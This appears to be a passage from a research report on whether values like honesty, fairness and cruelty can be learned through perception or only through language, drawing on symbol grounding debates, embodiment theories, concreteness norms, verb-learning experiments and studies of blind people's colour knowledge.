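# Which human values can be grounded in perception, and which only in language?

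## What it means to ground a value, and what language can add

A child who has seen ten cups can recognise another. Cups differ in colour and size, but they share a rough shape and a use, and the child can see the shape and try out the use. Honest acts have no common appearance. A shopper hands back extra change, a witness answers accurately, a student admits to not having read the book, and a friend stays silent where a lie would have been easy. Video of these acts would show hands, faces and some talking, much as video of lies would.

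A concept is the mental or computational representation that lets a learner sort cases and reason about them as one kind. A value concept represents something people consider good or bad in conduct, such as honesty or cruelty. How much of a value concept can a learner acquire by seeing, feeling, acting and watching others, and how much only through words? The question is primarily about children, but lately it also matters to engineers who want machines to acquire human values.

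In 1981, John McDowell suggested that however many instances of a value word we list, they may have nothing in common that anyone can state without value words. *Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen, 2014) reviews the debate that followed. One of its examples, from Margaret Little, is cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease somebody who is easily hurt, or to forget to invite someone to a party, while giving someone a painful spinal tap need not be. In another, from Simon Kirchin, a child badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, or it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. Even then, sharing the chocolate might be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings.

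Väyrynen thinks these examples prove less than they seem to, because nobody has managed to define "horse", "red" or "painful" in independent terms either, and none of these is a value word. Children learn to recognize horses without a definition, so the failure to define cruelty without the word "cruel" does not show that nobody could learn it from examples. Such learning requires the examples to share enough features that a learner can perceive. Examples of horses clearly do, but whether examples of cruelty or honesty do has to be investigated, and the answer probably differs from value to value.

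### The symbol grounding problem

Grounding is the link between a symbol or representation and what it stands for, made through perception, action, feeling or use. The standard account of why symbols need this link is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since every string of characters leads only to more strings. Codebreakers manage something similar with ancient scripts, but they rely on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language with only the dictionary to rely on. He saw the AI programs of his day in that position, because they manipulated symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols'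 shapes.

His solution starts with two abilities that need no language. A learner can discriminate, which means judging whether two things are the same or different and by how much. It can also identify, which means giving one response to all members of a category and withholding it from everything else. To identify horses, it has to find the features that reliably separate them from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. A name that rests on this ability is grounded, and grounded names can then ground new words through description alone. Someone who can identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra can learn the word from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the animal the first time they see one.

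In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with the language model GPT-4, Harnad (2025) estimates that the smallest set of content words that can define all the others in a dictionary has about 1,000 words, and that many different sets of this size would work. He warns against treating such a set as the list of words a child must learn by sight and touch, because lexicographers write dictionaries for adults. He does insist that some words must be grounded directly in experience rather than learned from definitions.

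"Honesty" does not have to be grounded directly, because it could be defined using other words. For example, honest people could be defined as those who do not try to make others believe what they themselves take to be false. This definition only helps a learner who already understands "try", "believe" and "false", and it is far from obvious that a learner could ground those words without language.

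### What counts as perception

People can ground values in more than what they see. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allows word meanings to be grounded in every sense and in internal channels such as muscle memory. Through the outer senses, people perceive things relevant to values, such as a crying face, a raised fist or two unequal piles of sweets. Through interoception, the perception of the state of one's own body, they feel pain, hunger, nausea and a racing heart. Anyone who has been in pain understands, without words, some of what is bad about cruelty.

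A learner can also learn from the consequences of its own actions. Harnad gives the example of a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them toxic. With nobody to ask, she has to eat them, sometimes fall ill, and slowly learn which features separate the toxic kinds from the edible ones. Harnad stresses that animals and infants learn many categories this way before they can name them, or without ever naming them. A child who grabs a toy and sees the other children walk off is learning from social consequences in the same way. A learner can also watch how others treat each other, seeing who helps, hits, shares or keeps away, without taking part.

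Non-linguistic data consists of recordings of all this: images, video, sound without speech, touch, bodily signals and behaviour, with no words or labels attached. This excludes a photograph with the caption "bullying", because the caption is a human judgement in words. It also excludes a collection of videos that somebody has sorted into folders named "fair" and "unfair", for the same reason.

### Recognising, applying, explaining, caring

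When people ask whether a child or a machine "has" a value, they may mean any of four things: recognising instances of it, applying it to new cases, explaining it, or being moved by it.

A learner that can tell an equal split of biscuits from a lopsided one recognises instances of fairness, at least of the kind it has met before. To apply the value to new cases, a child who learned fairness by sharing biscuits must also see that it bears on queues, exams and taxes, which don't resemble biscuits. Philosophers call concepts such as kind and cruel "thick" because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* takes McDowell's "mastery" of such a concept to mean something similar, namely using the word correctly in new cases and noticing one's own errors with it. McDowell doubted that a complete outsider could achieve this. In the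 encyclopedia's example, many philosophers think that someone who cannot even imaginatively enter into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" might memorise many instances and still misjudge the next one.

Explaining a value such as fairness means saying what makes an act fair and answering objections. This is a verbal skill almost by definition, so infants' lack of it is not evidence about what else they can do. Adults are not especially good at it either. They find it hard, for example, to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common.

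Having the concept of a value is distinct from caring about it, in machines as in people. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept", held that whether such a concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act. A person can have the concept and ignore the reason. A successful con artist needs an excellent grasp of honesty, including fine distinctions about what people will take on trust, but does not care about it. If McDowell was right, this detachment has a limit, because the con artist must still be able to see a situation as people who care about honesty would see it, even without sharing their concern.

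### Label, description, constituent

Language can contribute to a value concept in three ways, and "only through language" is a different claim for each.

A word can mark scattered cases as belonging together. The instances of an abstract concept are sparser and more varied than those of a concrete one, and *Grounding Abstractness* describes the shared word as a sort of glue between them. The instances may have no single feature in common. *Influence of language on perception and concept formation* gives democracy and games as examples of family resemblance, in which each feature belongs to only some members. Returning extra change and admitting to not having read a book have little in common on the surface, but a child who hears both called "honest" has a reason to look for a link. In *Naming a Lego World*, Granito, Scorolli and Borghi (2015) set out to test the view that abstract concepts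 rest on perception, action and emotion just as concrete ones do. On this view, words may help with learning concrete concepts and are crucial for learning abstract ones.

There is some doubt about how much labels help. *The role of language in emotion* reports that a shared label can lead ten-month-olds to group objects that do not look much alike. It also predicts that emotion words help infants connect sensations in their own bodies with expressions on other people's faces, but nobody had tested this directly when the article was published. In the best-known experiment on labels, from *Language is not Just for Talking* (Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, 2007), participants learned to sort "aliens" into those to approach and those to avoid. All of them received feedback after every response, and some also received a nonsense name for the category. These participants learned more easily, even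 though the name added no information.

That result now looks shaky. The *Language is not Just for Talking* page in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Kaicher and colleagues in 2026, in which participants with labels did not learn faster. The effect may depend on the category. In the computational model of *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, a label creates expectations about what sort of category is coming, which speeds up learning when the expectations fit and slows it down when they do not. Sorting aliens is also very different from learning honesty, so neither outcome is strong evidence about how people learn values.

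Language as description is less controversial. Sentences convey facts, reasons and rules that the learner has not experienced. Someone who knows the island can tell the castaway which mushrooms to avoid, and if she already knows the words for their features, she can avoid being poisoned. Lupyan and Bergen write in *How Language Programs the Mind* that animals can learn new tasks through training, whereas people become programmable from some point in early childhood. For values, the effect of a description can be drastic. If a film shows a clerk stamping a document, a viewer sees routine office work. The sentence "she knew it was a forgery" lets the viewer recognize the act as dishonest, which they could not have done by looking more closely at the film.

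Finally, language can be part of the thing people value. A promise is an utterance, or a sign used in place of one. Someone might observe two neighbours reliably helping each other for years, but unless one of them has somehow given their word, there is no promise to keep or break.

The claim that people can learn a certain value only through language can mean three things, depending on whether language supplies labels, descriptions or constituents. If it supplies labels, the learner could perceive every instance but would never have grouped them without a common word. An infant or an animal that groups them unprompted would refute this. If it supplies descriptions, this learner cannot observe the deciding facts, but a better-placed learner, such as one who watched the clerk discover the forgery, might not need to be told. If it supplies constituents, better senses would not help, because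 without language or some convention in its place there would be nothing to perceive. Even then, an onlooker without language could notice some of the effects, such as the anger that follows when a neighbour fails to turn up.

### Learning without words, and learning from words alone

Whether someone can learn a value without words is a separate question from whether they can learn it from words alone. Either could be enough for a given value, or a learner might need both together. Infants and animals provide evidence about learning without words. Evidence about learning from words alone used to be hard to find because every human reader also has a body, which is why language models now interest people who otherwise care little about them.

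A text-only model is a language model trained only on written text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such a model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts itself until it predicts the next word well. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Researchers disagree on whether the model's vectors and the text it produces are about the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that they are not. Two people on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the line and answers both people itself. It has never encountered a coconut as the islanders have, and its remarks about coconuts seem to mean something only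 to the people who read them.

Harnad shares that intuition. In his view, indirect grounding needs a directly grounded base, which GPT-4 lacks, so it has neither kind. Its definitions can ground a new word for a human reader, as a dictionary's can, but not for the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They separate five senses of "grounding" and argue that only reference, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, is relevant to the problem. Linking words to sensory images, as Harnad proposed, connects one representation to another and doesn't explain how the images refer to things in the world. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) instead requires that an internal state carry information about something in the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of doing so.

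In a post accompanying the publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models can meet both. Text carries traces of the world because people who live in the world wrote it, much as instruments connect people to quarks and testimony connects them to ancient cities. Further training for accuracy then preserves the internal states that help produce true answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that reference is the sense of grounding that matters but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

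Much of the inquiry into values can proceed without settling whether a model's word "honest" refers to honesty, because researchers can separately test whether the model sorts honest from dishonest acts as people do. Harnad's 1990 criterion was partly behavioural, requiring that a system be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols stand for. A text-only model can describe things and classify cases that somebody has already put into words, but it cannot look at a scene.

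A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can answer questions about images. An embodied agent, such as a robot, perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world. Neither necessarily shows what a learner could do without words, because training usually includes captions or instructions. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that having a camera or a body settles whether a system's internal states refer to things in the world. They argue that a language model that sends commands to a robot gains no grounding merely because another subsystem moves. They find a stronger case for grounding in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, body states and actions, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot choose successful actions.

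Engineers meet all these questions in value learning, where they try to have an AI system learn what people value from data instead of from a hand-written objective. The data may be text, ratings or, as in inverse reinforcement learning, behaviour from which the system infers a goal. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that shared concepts have to come before shared values. A young child may watch someone pour the same amount of juice into a tall glass and a wide one and still believe that the tall glass holds more. That child will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair division, even if both mean well. They also mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A system that learned fairness from pictures of shared drinks could similarly learn to match the levels in the glasses instead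 of the amounts.

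## How concepts without a visible referent get their meaning

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have asked how people understand words such as "justice" and "freedom", which name nothing we can see or touch. *Social semantics* places their theories on a spectrum, from those in which people store meanings as symbols, separate from the ways they experience the world, to those in which meanings consist of activity in the sensory and motor systems. Many theories lie in between and differ over which components of meaning matter for which concepts. Few of the experiments concern values, so applying each theory to honesty or fairness takes some interpretation.

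### Images, situations and feelings

In Allan Paivio's 1971 dual coding theory, as Connell and Lynott (2012) describe it, people have a verbal code for every concept and also an imagistic code for concrete ones. The images can be sounds or textures as well as sights. Someone who hears "cup" can recall both related words and the look and feel of a cup, but on hearing "justice" they recall words such as "court" and "judge", and any image comes through those words.

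The best evidence for this theory is the concreteness effect: people process, recognise and recall concrete words more easily than abstract ones, as we would expect if two codes work better than one. Anna Borghi calls the effect robust in *A Future of Words*, but notes that it was absent from some studies that controlled for how positive or negative the words were. The effect may also arise because concrete words bring a context to mind more readily, or because people have stronger perceptual experience of what they name. The theory also leaves abstract words in something like Harnad's Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where words lead to more words. This is not a problem if the chain soon reaches words that have images, but "honest" leads to "believe" and "false", which seem no easier to picture.

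In Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbol systems, seeing, handling and feeling things leave traces, and thinking about a cup partly re-enacts them. He argues that abstract concepts work the same way, except that people re-enact whole situations instead of objects, so these concepts don't consist only of links between words. According to *Emotional words can be embodied or disembodied*, Barsalou thinks these situations vary widely and consist mainly of emotional and social information. *Effects of Emotional and Sensorimotor Knowledge in Semantic Processing* describes how Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues extended the theory to emotion concepts. They say a situation includes the setting, people, objects and actions, sensations from inside the body, and thoughts about the past and the future.

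On this account, a shopper who hands back extra change remembers noticing the mistake, being tempted to keep the money, and thinking that the cashier would never find out, none of which a camera could record. Someone who has acted honestly therefore has better material for forming the concept of honesty than someone who has only watched others do so.

Barsalou's theory gets some support from what people write when researchers ask them to list the properties of concepts. *Using affective knowledge to generate and validate a set* reports that people mention experiences and feelings more often for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. But people can mention a feeling that accompanies justice even if it isn't part of what they mean by the word. A harder problem for the theory is explaining how people select the memories that belong to a concept. A shopper has countless memories of handling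 money, and the theory does not explain why she groups a particular one with her memory of admitting that she had not read a book.

Stavroula Kousta, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues propose that abstract concepts rest largely on emotion, while concrete ones rest more on perception and action. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* applies this idea to children, whose first abstract words may attach to feelings. For example, "love" might attach to the feeling of being cuddled. The article also cites an experiment in which emotional information helped adults process abstract words and sensorimotor information helped them process concrete ones.

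The proposal also predicts that abstract words will tend to be emotionally charged, and Winter (2022) found this tendency in ratings from ten languages, including Cantonese, Croatian and Indonesian. But in the same data, emotional grounding seemed to fit only a small subset of abstract concepts. Experiments that vary emotion and concreteness separately have also produced mixed results. *Differential Impact of Emotion on Semantic Processing of Abstract and Concrete Words* describes two studies of brain activity in which emotion made a difference only for concrete words, the opposite of what the proposal would suggest.

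Values may well belong to Winter's subset, since hardly anyone is neutral about cruelty, but a feeling rarely identifies a particular value. Supporters of the emotion account have suggested that people understand "justice" through the feelings that accompany a jury's verdict, such as joy, frustration and dismay. But the same verdict can bring joy to one family and dismay to another, and a wrongful conviction can delight people as much as a rightful one. Honesty and generosity may both inspire warmth, so that feeling alone can't distinguish them.

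### Clean hands and dirty tricks

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's conceptual metaphor theory connects abstract ideas to the body less directly. *The body and the fading away of abstract concepts and words* calls it probably the most influential of the theories in which people represent abstract and concrete concepts differently. According to the theory, people think about abstract domains using simple patterns from concrete ones, such as up and down or clean and dirty. English speakers talk about dirty tricks, upright citizens and debts of gratitude. If the theory is right, these phrases reflect how people think about morality, and a child who knows what it is like to be dirty already has part of the idea of wrongdoing.

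Some recent evidence suggests that space helps give abstract concepts their meaning. In *The role of vocabulary concreteness in modulating embodied semantic representations* (2026), people learning Chinese as a foreign language showed signs of perceptual and motor simulation for concrete words. For abstract words, the only bodily effects came from metaphors of vertical space.

For morality, the most famous evidence came from Zhong and Liljenquist, who reported in 2006 that a threat to people's moral purity makes them want to wash. They named this the Macbeth effect. Participants led to think about unethical events showed a stronger preference for cleansing products than those led to think about ethical ones. *Out, Damned Spot* describes several attempts to repeat one of the studies with the original materials, more participants, and samples from several countries. None found the effect. A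 meta-analysis of 15 studies, *The Relationship Between Immorality and Cleansing*, found a small average difference of 0.17 standard deviations. In studies from independent laboratories, the difference was 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Simone Schnall and colleagues had found that people judged wrongdoing less severely after being prompted to think of cleanliness, but this related finding also failed to replicate. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports two preregistered experiments that used original materials supplied by Schnall and enough participants (208 and 126) to be almost certain of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Neither experiment found an effect. The British Psychological Society's coverage of the meta-analysis mentions stronger evidence, including several independent replications, for the reverse idea that washing relieves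 a guilty conscience. Critics attribute much of the published support for cleansing effects in general to publication bias and flexible analysis.

These failures remove what looked like the most direct evidence that bodily cleanliness is part of how people understand morality. They do not refute conceptual metaphor theory, because people could think of wrongdoing as dirt without wanting to wash. But the metaphor could explain only a small part of what a child has to learn, since lying, theft and betrayal are all "dirty" and dirt cannot teach her the difference between them. The metaphor of debt explains more about fairness, because debts have sizes and people can repay too little or too much. But children presumably learn many of these metaphors from hearing adults talk, in which case some of the understanding that the theory attributes to bodily experience comes from language.

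### Learning from other people's words

Words As social Tools, a theory by Borghi and her colleagues, holds that all concepts rest on perception, action and emotion, but that abstract ones depend more on language and on what people learn from each other. In *Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning*, Fini and Borghi (2019) point out that concrete concepts have bounded, perceptible referents, so children can learn them more independently. A toddler alone with a cup can learn a lot about cups, but to learn what "unfair" means, she probably needs to complain that something is unfair and have somebody agree or explain why it isn't.

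*Abstract Concepts and Aging* describes two kinds of help beyond the shared word itself: explanations from other people, and inner speech, in which people re-explain a difficult word to themselves. Its evidence is that people learn abstract words later than concrete ones, and more through language than through perception. This fits the theory, but the measures usually come from adults' judgements of how people learn a word, and adults don't remember learning words like "fair". Abstract words might also come later because they are more complicated or because adults use them less with toddlers. A better test is whether people with limited access to language, such as those with developmental language disorder, have particular trouble with abstract words. Borghi, Mazzuca and colleagues (2021) turn to clinical groups for this reason in *Abstract Words as Social Tools*.

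A weakness of the theory is that it rules out very little. It allows sensation, emotion, social interaction and language to contribute to every concept, and its predictions are mainly about how much each contributes. A child who mastered an abstract concept entirely alone would be evidence against it, but a child who relied somewhat more on feelings than on explanations would not.

Guy Dove and Max Louwerse emphasise what people can get from words themselves. Dove regards language as a scaffold for thought. People acquire it through their bodies, by hearing and producing words, and can then use it to think about things they have never perceived. Louwerse argues that language reflects much of the structure of the perceptual world, because people talk about things in patterns that match how they experience them. A reader can therefore often rely on these patterns instead of imagining the scene.

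*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) provides good evidence that text contains a lot of information about experience. People rated how strongly they experience each concept through the various senses and through action, and simple statistical models predicted those ratings from representations built only from text. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same ranking of concepts and 0 no relation. Sight and hearing were easier to predict than smell and taste. However, the models had to learn from human ratings how to translate text patterns into sensory ones, so the result does not show that a reader with no experience could recover this information unaided.

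### What concreteness ratings measure

Much of this research depends on ratings of individual words. The standard English set comes from Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014), *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. According to *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, at least 25 people rated each word, shown without context, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), based on how directly they thought the senses give access to its meaning. "Banana" received 5.0 and "glory" 1.45.

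The table gives ratings for "cup" and for words related to values. The rating for "untruthfulness" comes directly from Brysbaert and colleagues. The others come from *SimLex 999*, a collection of word pairs for testing computer models of meaning. It appears to reproduce the same ratings, since the two sets agree on words such as "cardboard".

| Word | Mean concreteness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| cup | 5.00 |
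| steal | 3.84 |
| pain | 3.50 |
| harm | 2.62 |
| generous | 2.25 |
| cruel | 2.11 |
| untruthfulness | 1.73 |
| fraud | 1.68 |
| honest | 1.66 |
| immoral | 1.59 |
| justice | 1.45 |

Words about hurting people score higher than words about deceiving them, and "steal" scores more than two points above "fraud". A thief's hand in somebody's bag is easy to picture, but a fraud may look like any other sale. It is a fraud because the seller misleads the buyer. A learner needs the concept of belief to understand deception, and "belief" scores only 1.19 in the same collection, lower than any word in the table.

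It would be a mistake to read the table as a ranking of how much language each value requires.

Löhr (2021), in *What Are Abstract Concepts?*, objects that people rate the concreteness of word forms, and one form can stand for several concepts. In *SimLex 999*, "right" has a concreteness rating of 3.47, more than twice that of "justice", presumably because many raters thought of their right hand. "Saint" is rated 3.45 and "sinner" 3.07. Both words refer to people, who are visible, but nobody can tell by looking whether a person is a saint or a sinner.

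Raters also disagree, especially about words in the middle of the scale. In *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, Pollock observes that the instructions are easy to follow for "apple", which people have seen, touched and tasted, and for "serendipity", which offers no direct sensory experience. For other words, raters have to decide for themselves what counts as sensory experience. All 28 people who rated "sled" gave it a 5, but "pushiness" averaged 2.48 with a standard deviation of 1.24, so raters had quite different opinions about whether one can see somebody being pushy.

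*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* warns that a single concreteness rating may give too much weight to vision and too little to senses such as smell. A feeling in the stomach could therefore count for little in the rating of a value, even if it is central to the concept. Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019), in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, avoided this problem by collecting separate ratings for each sense across 39,707 concepts. As *Sensorimotor distance* explains, participants rated from 0 to 5 how far they experienced each concept by seeing, hearing, touching, smelling, tasting and "sensations inside the body", and others rated five kinds of bodily action. The ratings for inner sensations allow researchers to study interoception separately, and Borghi cites work by Connell and colleagues in which it proved especially important for emotional concepts.

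Even these ratings come from adults who already know the words. An adult may report feeling something at the thought of injustice because she has learned what injustice is. The ratings therefore show which experiences people associate with a concept they already have, but not whether those experiences would have been enough to form it.

### Do value concepts have to come through language?

The low scores for "honest" and "justice" may suggest that the instances of a value share no perceptual feature. If so, a learner has no reason to group them without a label, and labels come from language.

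The first premise is plausible if a perceptual feature has to be something like a colour or a shape. *Abstract concepts in interaction* points out that abstract concepts have no single object as a referent. But people also perceive relations. Two equal piles of biscuits look different from two equal piles of coins, but anyone can see that the piles in each pair match. A learner who notices this has found something that many fair divisions have in common. Helping may also have a relational feature, since one person is trying to do something and another makes it easier. The learner has to recognise what the first person is trying to do to perceive this, which is harder than comparing piles but does not obviously require words.

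Honesty is also a relation between what people convey and what they believe, but the learner can perceive only what they convey. Two witnesses may give the same false answer in the same tone of voice, one lying and the other mistaken. There is a similar problem with fairness when it depends on more than equal amounts. If one child gets more biscuits because she did all the baking, a learner who did not see the baking will perceive only an unequal split.

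Feelings could supply a common feature where the scenes do not. Kicking a dog and leaving someone out of a party look nothing alike, but both may make an onlooker wince. This report treats interoception as perception, so a shared feeling counts against the first premise in the case of cruelty. But the onlooker may also wince when a doctor performs a painful spinal tap for good reasons, which isn't cruel. And some feelings arise only after the learner understands what is happening. A viewer who thinks a forged document is genuine feels no indignation at the clerk who stamps it.

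The second premise leaves out other people's reactions. Suppose a child's parents look stern when she hits her brother, takes his toy or hides his shoes. She has a reason to group these acts even if nobody names them. Similarly, falling ill gives Harnad's castaway a reason to group toxic mushrooms that look different. If a stern look counts as a kind of label, the second premise holds, but the conclusion does not follow, because this kind of label does not come from language.

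Parents' reactions are much less precise than their words. Parents may look equally stern about a lie, a broken vase and muddy shoes, and they may smile at a polite lie. A child who relied on their faces would learn something like "what gets me into trouble", which includes broken vases and leaves out polite lies. But a parent can use the word "lie" for both a harmless fib and a serious deception, whether or not she is angry.

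Labels also pose a problem for the argument from dissimilar instances. If honest acts had nothing in common that a learner could detect, hearing the word "honest" would let her memorise the acts people had named but would not help her with the next one. If they do have something in common, the word may help her find it, but she might also have found it without the word. Labels can shorten the search, perhaps so much that no child would succeed without them. But that is a claim about how much experience and time a learner needs, which the argument cannot establish.

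Descriptions can supply the side of the relation that the learner cannot perceive. She can learn what separates the lying witness from the mistaken one by hearing "He knew the answer was wrong," and why the biscuits were shared unequally by hearing "she did all the baking." The learner could have seen the baking if she had arrived an hour earlier, but the witness's belief is harder to observe.

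## What people learn when sight or language is missing

Researchers can investigate how much people learn from words and how much from perception by studying learners who lack one of the two. Adults can watch a conversation with the sound off, and people blind from birth learn about colour without seeing it. It is harder to study people who have no language, because nearly every child grows up with some. Little of this research concerns values directly, but much of it concerns words such as "think" and "know", which a learner needs in order to understand deception.

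### Guessing words from silent video

In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (1998), Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues filmed four mothers playing with their toddlers and picked out the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. They then showed silent clips to 84 students. A beep marked each moment a mother had said a particular word, and after six beeps the students made a final guess at the word. They knew whether it was a noun or a verb.

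The students identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Nobody guessed "think", "know", "like", "love" or "say". Seeing more examples did not always help, because the students increasingly guessed vague words such as "look" and "play", which fit almost any scene of a mother with a toddler. By the end, the most popular guess was wrong for 18 of the 24 verbs. Someone who heard a beep in place of "honest" might similarly settle on "nice".

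Other students rated how easily each word brought a picture, sound or other sensory experience to mind. These ratings predicted success so well that whether a word was a noun or a verb made no further difference.

Gillette and colleagues also gave 120 students clues to the 24 verbs the mothers used most often in another set of recordings. Some students saw only the nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order. Others saw each sentence's structure, with nonsense words in place of the nouns and verbs.

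| Clues | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Silent video | 7.7% |
| Nouns | 16.5% |
| Silent video and nouns | 29% |
| Sentence structure | 51.7% |
| Sentence structure and nouns | 75% |
| Sentence structure, nouns and silent video | 90.4% |

Sentence structure was especially useful for verbs about seeing, wanting and thinking. From structure alone, students identified 90% of these verbs, compared with 40% of the others. This is because a verb followed by a whole clause is likely to be about what someone thinks, perceives or says. For example, we can say "she thinks that it's raining" but not "she throws that it's raining".

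Snedeker and Gleitman (2004) repeated the experiment with 84 students and longer clips. In their version, "Did you play with the elephant?" became "Did er PILK with the ramermok?" Students answered correctly 38% of the time with structure alone, 18% with video and 17% with nouns. The advantage of structure was smaller than before, but it again came mainly from verbs that don't name a specific action. Video helped more with verbs such as "push" and "throw".

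These clips showed the scene from across the room, whereas a toddler sees it from much closer. *Seeking Meaning* (Chen, Zhang and Yu, 2025) instead used footage from cameras on toddlers' heads, and tested only concrete action verbs such as "shake" and "stack". Adults identified 23% of the verbs from video alone and 54% when they also heard the rest of the sentence. So language helps a lot even when the action is visible, perhaps because any action fits several descriptions. A child who hands another child a toy may be sharing it, lending it, returning it or doing as she was told.

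Some pairs of words describe the same events. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* gives "chase" and "flee", and "buy" and "sell", as examples. If a rabbit is chasing an elephant, the elephant is fleeing the rabbit, so a learner can't work out which word is which by watching more chases. In an experiment that Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues (2005) describe in *Hard Words*, children as young as three used word order to decide what a made-up verb meant. Those who heard "The rabbit is glorping the elephant" tended to think that "glorping" meant chasing, while those who heard "The elephant is glorping the rabbit" tended to think it meant running away.

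### Missing the word or missing the concept

The students who failed to guess "think" knew what thinking is, but they had no way to tell that the beep stood for it. The experiments show that silent scenes are a poor guide to which word expresses a thought, but they don't show that a child needs the word to have the concept.

Gleitman and colleagues suspect that young children, much like the students, already have many of the concepts and mainly need to find out which word goes with which. One of their examples is "fair", which they think every child with a sibling learns quickly, although it is hard to see how anyone could point to an instance. On the rival view, children learn such words late because they cannot yet form the concepts. The students' results count somewhat against this view, since adults with mature concepts made the same pattern of errors as toddlers when they had only the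 scene to go on. But two causes can produce the same pattern, and Gillette and colleagues accept that conceptual development may also play a part.

*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* reports that three-year-olds understand sentences with "want" as adults do, even when the other person's desire conflicts with their own. Children of the same age are known to have trouble with "think" when it reports a false belief. Desires and beliefs are both invisible, so invisibility alone does not explain why one is harder to understand than the other. If the difference is real, children may understand a helper's goal well before they understand what a liar is trying to hide.

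Language can at least draw a child's attention to beliefs. Gleitman and colleagues report a study in which adults and four-year-olds watched stories and guessed the meaning of a made-up verb. In one version of a story, a boy called Matt brings food to his grandmother, who is really a big cat in disguise. In another version, she really is his grandmother. Afterwards a character says either that Matt "gorps that his grandmother is under the covers" or that he "gorps a basket of food".

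When the characters' beliefs were true, 7% of the children's guesses were belief verbs such as "think". This rose to 27% when a character was mistaken, and to 41% when the verb also came before a "that" clause. In that last case, the figure for adults was 85%. Both the character's mistake and the grammar thus helped the children guess belief verbs.

This help seems to depend on the kind of sentence. *The Role of the Visual Versus Verbal Modality in Learning Novel Verbs* reports a school study in which verbal teaching worked better than visual teaching for action verbs, but not for mental ones. The mental verbs had meanings such as "think about sweets", with no clause after them. One explanation in the article is that learners usually recognize a belief verb by the clause that follows it.

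Grammar probably helps less with value words. Only some adjectives fit the gap in "It was ___ of him to leave": "kind", "cruel", "honest" and "rude" do, but "heavy" doesn't. A learner who knew enough English could work out that the speaker is judging what the man did, but not whether the judgement is favourable. Gillette and colleagues make the same point about "freeze" and "burn", which occur in the same structures despite having opposite meanings. To tell "kind" from "cruel", the learner would need to know how his leaving affected somebody, which she could find out by watching or being told.

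### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that people learn simple ideas through the senses. Gleitman (1990) took this to imply that blind people could learn the words "statue" and "sweet" but not "picture", "see" or "red". She and Barbara Landau tested this with blind children. One four-year-old, Kelli, knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Snedeker and Gleitman add that blind children quickly learn to use "look" and "see" well.

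Colour is a good test because it has no equivalent in touch or hearing. Studies going back to Marmor's in 1978 have found that blind adults know which colours resemble each other. Their knowledge also goes beyond a list of facts, as the National Eye Institute (2021) describes research in which people born blind understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour.

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) investigated how blind people might work out colours that nobody has told them about. Nineteen people blind from birth and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours each of 60 objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but not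 the other.

Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. On average, each blind participant's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for the other sighted participants. The two groups often explained their answers differently. One sighted person mentioned the colourful fairy tale books at home, while a blind person reasoned that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

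If Hauptman and colleagues are right, the blind participants learned through language why people make things colourful, and could apply that understanding to new objects. Explanations of values could work the same way. A child who has heard why it is unfair to look at another player's cards may recognise other forms of cheating that she has never seen.

Blind people's knowledge of appearance has gaps, though, and many concern animals. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people. According to the summary in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted people judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

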